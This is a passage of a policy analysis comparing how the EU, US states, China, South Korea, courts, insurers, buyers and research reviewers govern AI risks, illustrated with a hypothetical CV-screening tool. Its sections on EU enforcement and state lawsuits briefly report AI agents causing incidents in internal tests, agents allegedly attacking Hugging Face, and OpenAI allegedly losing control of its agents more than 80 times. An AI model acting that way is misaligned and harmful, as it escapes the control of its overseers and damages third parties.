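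In an April 2026 letter to the European Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman called the lack of public minutes and membership lists a significant issue. The EU's highest court has ruled that the public has a right to see finished harmonised standards, but has not ruled on whether this right extends to records of how a committee wrote them. The Ombudsman closed its case on 25 November with the decision *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), which found no maladministration. The decision accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards, and encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

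The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards are late or inadequate, which would put the decision with a public body. In February the Commission had no plans to do so. It has since proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one that governs European standards bodies, according to Adach (2026) in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for OpenForum Europe, an organisation that promotes open technology.

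### General-purpose models in the EU

The foundation model inside the CV tool comes under a different part of the Act, which already applies. Its developer must document the model, give vendors the information they need to build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

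Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still meet their legal duties and show the Commission in some other way that they comply.

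The code's safety chapter names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A developer must also consider other possible systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but it decides which of them qualify. The code sets some rules on method, but the developer defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable. It must normally involve outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when it can't find qualified ones.

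Even the simpler commitments have needed explaining. Fifteen months after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explained how to interpret the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for risk. It distinguishes people who own a risk, those who support and monitor them, those who oversee the whole and those who provide assurance that the system works. The study includes a checklist, which a technical standard might have contained from the start.

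No such standard is on the way. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not asked for standards on general-purpose models as of October, and the code, unlike a harmonised standard, gives no presumption of compliance.

The law requires these developers to provide a figure for only one social effect, energy consumption. They must record a model's known or estimated energy consumption and give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish it. In *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (October 2026), the European Ombudsman urged the Commission to do more with this part of the Act. The AI Office could probably produce the first comparable set of energy figures for large models by asking every developer the same question and specifying the same measurement boundary.

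Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order changes and take a model off the EU market. It can also fine the model's developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The July regulation also made the AI Office the main supervisor of systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on one of its own models, the AI Office would usually supervise it. The vendor in the CV example uses another company's model, so a national authority supervises it instead.

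The Commission has begun to use these powers over safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. The companies might have a defence against any formal action, because the Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and AI agents caused some of the incidents during internal tests.

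Three non-profits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, have urged EU leaders to go further. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, they argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. This seems right, and it applies even more to hiring tools, which could come from thousands of vendors and fall under national authorities that in some countries barely exist yet.

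### California and New York on frontier models

In the United States, only the states have broad, binding AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts its main duties on those with revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and what thresholds they use. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

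Voluntary safety frameworks weren't legally enforceable, but under California's SB 53, a large developer that violates its own published framework breaks the law. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer can still withdraw a commitment by rewriting its framework, though it must publish the new version and justify any material change within 30 days.

A company that writes its own safety standard also gets the first chance to interpret it, which matters when the wording is unclear. In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyberattack abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and called its own wording ambiguous.

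New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the Californian law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither law specifies how to test a model, defines an acceptable level of risk, or requires an outside audit.

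The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company with the full duties, and far less for the others. The EU could fine that same company about fifteen times as much for a violation.

Both states also use the amount of computing power to decide which models count. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. SB 53 counts later stages of training as well as the first, so those models fall outside it only if the company's figure included every stage. The EU's presumption starts at 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate a smaller model if its abilities justify it. A lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *Setting the standards for AI* sees "very substantial inconsistencies" between the new laws of different jurisdictions, and a model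 could easily be covered by the EU's law but not by California's.

### Automated decisions in California and Colorado

The laws on frontier models wouldn't help an applicant with a career gap. California's privacy agency has separate rules for automated decisions, including those about hiring. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses technology to replace or substantially replace human judgment in these decisions must notify people beforehand and, on request, explain how it used the technology. People can opt out in some cases.

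The business must also write a risk assessment that describes the processing, its benefits, its safeguards and its possible harms to people, which can include discrimination and lost economic opportunities. The stated aim is to restrict or stop the processing if the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits. Assessments of activities that began before 2026 must be finished by 31 December 2027. Businesses must send the agency their first summaries by 1 April 2028, and a senior manager must vouch for each one. The agency can ask for the full assessment, but nobody has to publish it.

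Whether the CV tool comes under these rules depends on what the recruiter does. A recruiter counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the tool's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who reads the top 100 CVs may meet this test for those 100, but not for the 1,900 that nobody reads. Setting the cut-off isn't a review of anybody's application, though the employer might argue that it counts as human involvement.

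Colorado passed a stronger law in 2024 but never enforced it. The law would have required developers and deployers to take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to assess high-risk systems every year. Businesses complained that the duty was costly and vague. Legislators first postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. Before the replacement, xAI had sued to block the original law, and the US Justice Department had joined the case on xAI's side.

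The new Colorado law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Deployers must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision, explain an adverse result, and let them correct wrong data and have a human reconsider. An applicant in Denver may therefore learn that the CV tool marked down a career gap, which is more than most applicants learn. But each applicant sees only one rejection, so a pattern across 2,000 of them would come to light only if the attorney general investigated.

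| Law | List of effects | Method | Threshold | Independent checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks | The developer's own, published | The developer's own, published | No compulsory audit; the attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risks | The developer's own, published | The developer's own, published | No compulsory audit; a new state office oversees developers |
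| California's rules on automated decisions | Harms to people, including discrimination | The business's own | Whether risks outweigh benefits, in the business's judgment | The privacy agency, on request |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Adverse decisions about individuals | None | None | Human review of single cases; the attorney general |

### NIST's framework and federal policy

The United States already has an outline of a national method for managing AI risks, a voluntary framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, published in January 2023. The framework groups the work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists 72 suggested outcomes, such as documenting the test sets and metrics a team used. A 2024 supplement lists twelve risks of generative AI, including harmful bias and environmental impacts.

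NIST's framework is useful as a checklist and has influenced many company policies. It deliberately sets no threshold, and states that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". An employer could record the CV tool's 20-point gap and accept it under either this framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

States can give such a voluntary document legal weight. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence in some cases to companies that follow NIST's framework. The defence is a weaker version of Europe's presumption of compliance, and it rewards a company for following a process whose results the company judges for itself.

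The list of effects has also become a political issue. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. If NIST follows that instruction literally, the framework could lose much of its material on energy and some of its material on bias. Employers that rely on it would then have less reason to test for either.

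Congress has passed no general law on AI and has declined to stop states from passing their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considers burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply with each one unless a court blocks it.

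Supporters of the order argue that fifty different sets of rules would burden small companies most and slow the country in its competition with China. The first claim has some force, since a vendor of hiring tools already faces different duties in New York City, California and Colorado. A federal standard for measuring the effects of hiring tools would solve the problem, but the administration has mostly proposed to remove the state rules, and its September accord with six developers was voluntary. This could change next year. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report.

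### Ethics committees and test quotas in China

China regulates AI research as well as products. Rules on science ethics that took effect in December 2023 require universities, institutes and companies to set up an ethics committee if they do sensitive research in the life sciences, medicine or AI. The committee must have at least seven members, including people from outside the organisation and experts in ethics and law. It normally decides within 30 days whether a project may start, and reviews approved projects at least once a year.

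Outside experts must conduct a second review of some projects, including AI systems that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people's safety or health. In 2026 the industry ministry and nine other government bodies issued trial rules specific to AI. Under these rules, committees look at fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. To assess fairness, a committee asks how developers selected the training data and what they did to prevent bias and discrimination.

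A committee could stop the CV tool at the research stage, before any employer had bought it. No European or American rule does this. But the committee asks questions and has no agreed test to apply, and it usually belongs to the organisation whose work it judges. The rules don't require committees to publish their decisions, so outsiders can't tell how often they refuse projects.

China's rules for public chatbots are much more exact. A national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks. Nine of them are kinds of discrimination, including by sex, age, occupation and health. Developers have to write at least 2,000 test questions that together cover all 31 risks. Testers try the model on at least 1,000 of these, chosen at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators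 expect developers to meet it when they register a service, and can run their own tests before registration. Hundreds of services have registered.

All four parts of a common measure are present here: a list, a method, a threshold and a state agency that checks. It is the most complete example in any large jurisdiction, but it also shows that a complete measure is not necessarily a good one. The first group of risks on the list covers content that offends "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. A chatbot that discusses Chinese politics freely would fail for that reason, even if it treated job applicants fairly.

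A model can also meet the single threshold while doing badly on one kind of risk. Suppose 450 of the 2,000 questions concern discrimination. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 225 of them. If the model answered 100 of those unacceptably and everything else well, it would fail 44% of the questions on discrimination and still score 90% overall. A separate limit for each group of risks would prevent this with almost no extra work. The rules also cover only services offered to the public, so they probably wouldn't apply to a CV tool sold to employers.

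### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it singles out uses that can seriously affect people, including hiring. It calls these "high-impact" AI. A company that offers such a system must have a plan for managing risks, be able to explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records of all this. A company that isn't sure whether its product is high-impact can ask the science ministry to decide.

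The Act is less strict than the European one in almost every respect. Companies only have to "endeavour" to assess a high-impact system's effects on fundamental rights, although government buyers are supposed to prefer products that have been assessed. The duties fall on businesses that develop AI or supply products and services that use it, so an employer that only buys the CV tool probably has few or none. The law sets no test for bias and no limit on it, and it doesn't require an outside audit. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is less than many vendors would pay for a careful assessment.

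Korean officials openly chose this approach because they wanted a legal framework that wouldn't slow a domestic industry competing with much larger American and Chinese firms. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so until January 2027 at the earliest, a vendor that ignores the rules on hiring tools risks little more than a request to correct the problem.

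## Liability, insurance, purchasing and research review

Even a vendor that no AI regulator oversees can be sued, and it needs customers and probably insurance. Judges, insurers and buyers can each demand evidence of how its product affects people. Research funders and publishers can ask about effects earlier, before a product exists.

### How courts decide what counts as careless

In the United States, someone who sues a company for carelessness must usually prove negligence. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that this requires showing that the company owed a duty of care, fell short of it and caused an injury. The usual test is "reasonable care", meaning what a prudent developer should do, regardless of what other developers do.

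In 1932, a court held a tugboat company liable for not having working radios on its tugs, even though few tug owners supplied them then. Without radios, the crews had missed weather warnings and lost barges in a storm. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI developers, who would have a duty to act on their safety logs and risk assessments once they have them. On this view, the CV tool's vendor couldn't excuse itself by showing that its rivals don't test for career gaps either.

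A published standard makes such a case easier to argue. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, American courts often treat a breach of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and they also consider industry standards. Choi adds that following a standard is persuasive evidence of care, though not proof. A voluntary standard could therefore help decide a lawsuit even if no legislature had adopted it.

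Without a standard, the two sides can argue about almost everything. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case, under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution and

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose testing for career gaps and fixing what the test finds would cost the vendor $50,000, and the possible harm is $2 million. At a 10% probability of harm, the expected loss is $200,000 and skipping the test is careless. At 1%, the expected loss is $20,000 and skipping the test is reasonable. The two sides can hire experts who prefer different ways of measuring the probability. The vendor's lawyer could also quote NIST's risk framework on the "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods".

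Choi suggests courts could judge AI developers by customary care, as they judge doctors. Experts would have to testify about what developers normally do, which would at least put the custom on record. But if developers customarily publish almost nothing about an effect, a developer that published nothing would meet the standard.

Negligence law is unlikely to help a rejected applicant because courts often dismiss claims for purely financial losses, such as wages from a job someone never got. Discrimination law is more promising because some claims require proof only of an unjustified unequal effect, not of carelessness. Derek Mobley, who says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none, sued Workday itself in 2023. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a vendor could be liable as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 provisionally let the age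 discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies that its software discriminates. Such a suit can force a vendor to hand over results from many employers, which might reveal the 50 people whom all 30 employers rejected.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law. Developers would owe a duty of care covering some economic and emotional injuries, and a jury could hear a case without further proof of carelessness when a model had behaved much as a criminal would. That would help with glaring failures, but probably not with a hiring tool whose rejection rate is 20 percentage points higher for one group.

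The main weakness of liability is that it can penalize vendors for investigating their own systems. A vendor that tests for career gaps creates a document that a claimant can later use against it. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence law overall, concludes that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, and that regulation before harm occurs is urgently needed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits if they meet a privately certified standard of care. This could make developers less afraid to test, but a weak standard would also protect careless developers.

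### Ten states against OpenAI

Ten American states sued OpenAI in 2026. Florida's Attorney General filed the first complaint on 1 June. Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), and California followed in November. The table lists their allegations, which no court has yet tested at trial.

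| Who sued | Legal grounds | Main allegations | What the state measures OpenAI against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Ten counts, including negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance | ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and violence, and OpenAI tested it too little | "Appropriate care", and the safety that ordinary consumers expect |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | State consumer protection laws | ChatGPT endangered children, and OpenAI misled customers about its safety | What OpenAI told its customers |
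| California | Unfair competition and public nuisance | OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face | OpenAI's public assurances and internal policies |

Florida's negligence count against OpenAI alleges that the company "failed to adequately test the safety of ChatGPT" but doesn't name a test it should have run or a result that would have been good enough. Without a common standard, experts would have to supply both at trial.

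California avoids much of this difficulty by relying on OpenAI's own policies and admissions. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A judge can compare a company's conduct with its own policies without deciding what every developer should do. But vague policies give a court less to compare that conduct with, so lawyers may advise developers to write vaguer ones.

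OpenAI told Xinhua that it had introduced parental controls and other protections for young users, and would work with states on industry-wide rules. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a private lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. Foreseeability and duty may be harder for claimants to establish than the quality of the testing.

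Lawsuits could cost developers far more than regulators' fines. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. California can seek at most $1 million for one breach of its law on frontier AI. Some of the October suits also ask courts to restrict self-improving models unless developers can show that the models are aligned with human values. A judge who granted that request would need a test of alignment, and developers haven't agreed on one.

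### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the EU's revised Product Liability Directive into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). The new rules cover products that reach the market after that date. Only about a third of the countries had published draft bills by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), so some will probably be late.

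Under the directive, someone injured by a product has to prove that it was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The revision extends this rule to AI and other software, and Inside Privacy lists psychological harm among the damage people can claim for. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If it refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, the court presumes a defect.

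That presumption makes a regulator's standards useful to claimants, but the AI Act's requirements for hiring tools don't apply until December 2027, so for the first year a claimant can't point to a breach of them. In most countries a manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. Poor measurement methods could make that easier to prove.

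The directive changes very little for the CV tool because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise notes that sellers of AI agents will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agents lose.

An AI Liability Directive might have helped as a companion to the AI Act. The European Commission proposed one in 2022, giving discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim the law would make easier, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want it back, while a leading centre-right member considers the AI Act sufficient. However, the AI Act doesn't provide compensation, so it can't fully replace a liability law.

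### What an insurer needs to know

An insurer has a direct interest in measuring harm because it pays for it. To set a price, it starts with

expected loss = probability of a claim × average cost of a claim

and adds its costs and a margin. If one hiring-tool vendor in 100 faces a $2 million claim each year, the expected loss per vendor is $20,000. If it is one in 20, the expected loss is $100,000. Past claims normally settle the question, but AI products have a short history and change often.

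Shared foundation models also expose insurers to many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 200 vendors, each with a 1% chance of a claim each year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about two a year, and fewer than one year in 200 will bring more than six. Now suppose all 200 tools use the same model, and the only risk is a 1% chance each year of a flaw that affects them all. The average is still two claims a year, but about one year in 100 will bring 200 claims, costing $400 million.

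Insurers have solved a similar measurement problem for cars. In the United States, they fund an institute that crash-tests cars, publishes ratings and checks those ratings against real accidents. The institute found that drivers of cars rated "good" in one frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". No benchmark for AI bias has comparable evidence that its scores predict harm.

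Many insurers have so far responded to AI by excluding it from their policies. Recamara (2026), in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*, reports that standard wording for removing generative AI from general liability policies has been available since January. The wording comes from the Insurance Services Office, an American company. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that by August there were 2,369 records of such exclusions in force and no state-approved product to replace the lost cover.

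General liability policies mostly cover injuries and damaged property, so these exclusions matter less to the CV tool's vendor than a change in professional liability cover, which pays for mistakes in a company's work. Lucas (2026) writes in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions are spreading there too. Other policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputed claims, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) quotes the head of the insurance broker Marsh warning that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". The warning is reasonable because so much ordinary software contains AI, although brokers earn money by arranging cover.

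A few specialist firms test AI systems before insuring them. Armilla, a Canadian company that works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a model and then offers cover in case its performance later falls. AIUC, an American start-up, links insurance for AI agents to an outside audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. These firms have created a method, a threshold and a check, with money at stake if they are wrong. But each firm chooses what to measure. The "society" section of AIUC-1 covers cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, so an audit against it wouldn't show how a hiring tool treats carers.

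The main weakness of insurance is that insurers measure only the harms they expect to pay for. If rejected applicants rarely find out what happened and rarely sue, a tool that harms thousands of them is cheap to insure. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often have little reason to reduce risk, since they can raise premiums or exclude it from coverage instead. The 2026 exclusions fit this argument well.

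### What buyers can demand

Buyers can ask for evidence before they pay, without waiting for a claim or a new law. In 2021 the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies that includes Walmart, Nike and IBM, published 55 questions for employers to ask vendors of hiring software. Shared questions save vendors from filling in a different form for each customer, but they don't make the answers comparable.

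The United States government has more detailed rules for its own agencies. Under a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025, AI is "high-impact" if an agency uses its output as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, someone's access to employment. An agency that let the CV tool decide which applicants a recruiter reads would probably be covered. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these minimum requirements or stop using the system:

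| Requirement | What it would mean for the CV tool |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | The agency tests the tool in conditions like those of real hiring, by sending it CVs and studying the scores if it can't see the model |
| Impact assessment | The agency records the purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights; someone outside the project reviews this, and an official signs to accept the risk |
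| Monitoring | Staff look for worse performance or new harm after launch |
| Human oversight | Trained staff can step in |
| Appeals | Rejected applicants can ask for a human review where appropriate |

A second memorandum from the same month, on contracts, requires vendors to let agencies test and monitor what they buy and to notify them before adding new AI features. An agency could learn from such a notice that the vendor was about to replace its foundation model.

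These rules are among the most practical in any country, but each agency chooses its own test and decides how large a gap between groups to accept. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive requirements.

Purchasing rules can produce comparable reports when a standard already exists. American agencies have to buy technology that disabled people can use, so many software companies fill in a common form, marking whether a product "supports" each criterion of the accessibility standard. Buyers can use the forms to compare products, but the companies are assessing their own products, and a federal review in 2023 found that fewer than a third of agencies' most-viewed web pages, documents and videos fully complied with the standard.

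The main weakness of purchasing rules is that they reflect what the buyer cares about. In December 2025 the budget office told agencies to require "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" from the language models they buy, following an order from President Trump against "woke AI". Vendors must supply a model card or similar document, and a vendor that breaks the terms may have to pay for its model's removal. The government could use the same contracts to demand the four counts for each group of applicants, but it hasn't. A small employer that wants those counts has little bargaining power, and applicants have none because they aren't the customer.

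### Reviewing research before there is a product

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every submitted paper to include a statement of its "broader impact", covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society. The conference received about 9,500 papers and accepted about 1,900. It rejected four for ethical reasons, but a poor statement alone was not grounds for rejection. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues studied 300 of the statements and found that some described specific consequences for specific people, while others were very general.

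In 2021, after one year, NeurIPS replaced the requirement with a checklist, which now includes a question about whether the paper discusses positive and negative effects on society, among many other questions. Authors can answer "no" or "not applicable" if they explain why. The checklist takes less time to complete and is still in use, but it doesn't require authors to predict an effect that a later reader could check. Both versions also came too late in the research process to change much, because the researchers had already done the work.

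Under Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, researchers can't receive money from participating grant programmes until they have described their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them, and a panel of academics has responded. In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals for an AI grant programme. It asked for further work on all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually let all 41 go ahead.

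Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who created the review, evaluated it in 2021. All 26 researchers who answered the survey were willing to use it again, and 15 (58%) said it had influenced the design of their project. With so few answers, the true share could be from 37% to 77%. Respondents may also have been polite about a panel that controls their funding, and nobody compared the finished projects with similar ones that had no review. Still, a majority reporting an influence on design is better evidence of an effect than exists for most ethics codes. Stanford later extended the review to other grant programmes.

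Most company research falls outside both systems. NeurIPS can question only submitted papers, and a developer can release a model with a system card and no conference paper. Stanford's panel gets its power from grants, which a company that pays for its own research doesn't need. American rules on human research don't fill the gap, because they mainly bind research with federal funding or oversight, and review boards aren't supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. China is an exception because it requires companies doing sensitive AI research to have ethics committees.

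Company research can easily escape review. In 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether their moods would change. Two of the researchers had links to Cornell University, but Cornell's review board decided it didn't need to examine the project because Facebook had run the experiment itself. After a public outcry in 2014, Facebook set up a review process staffed by its own employees.
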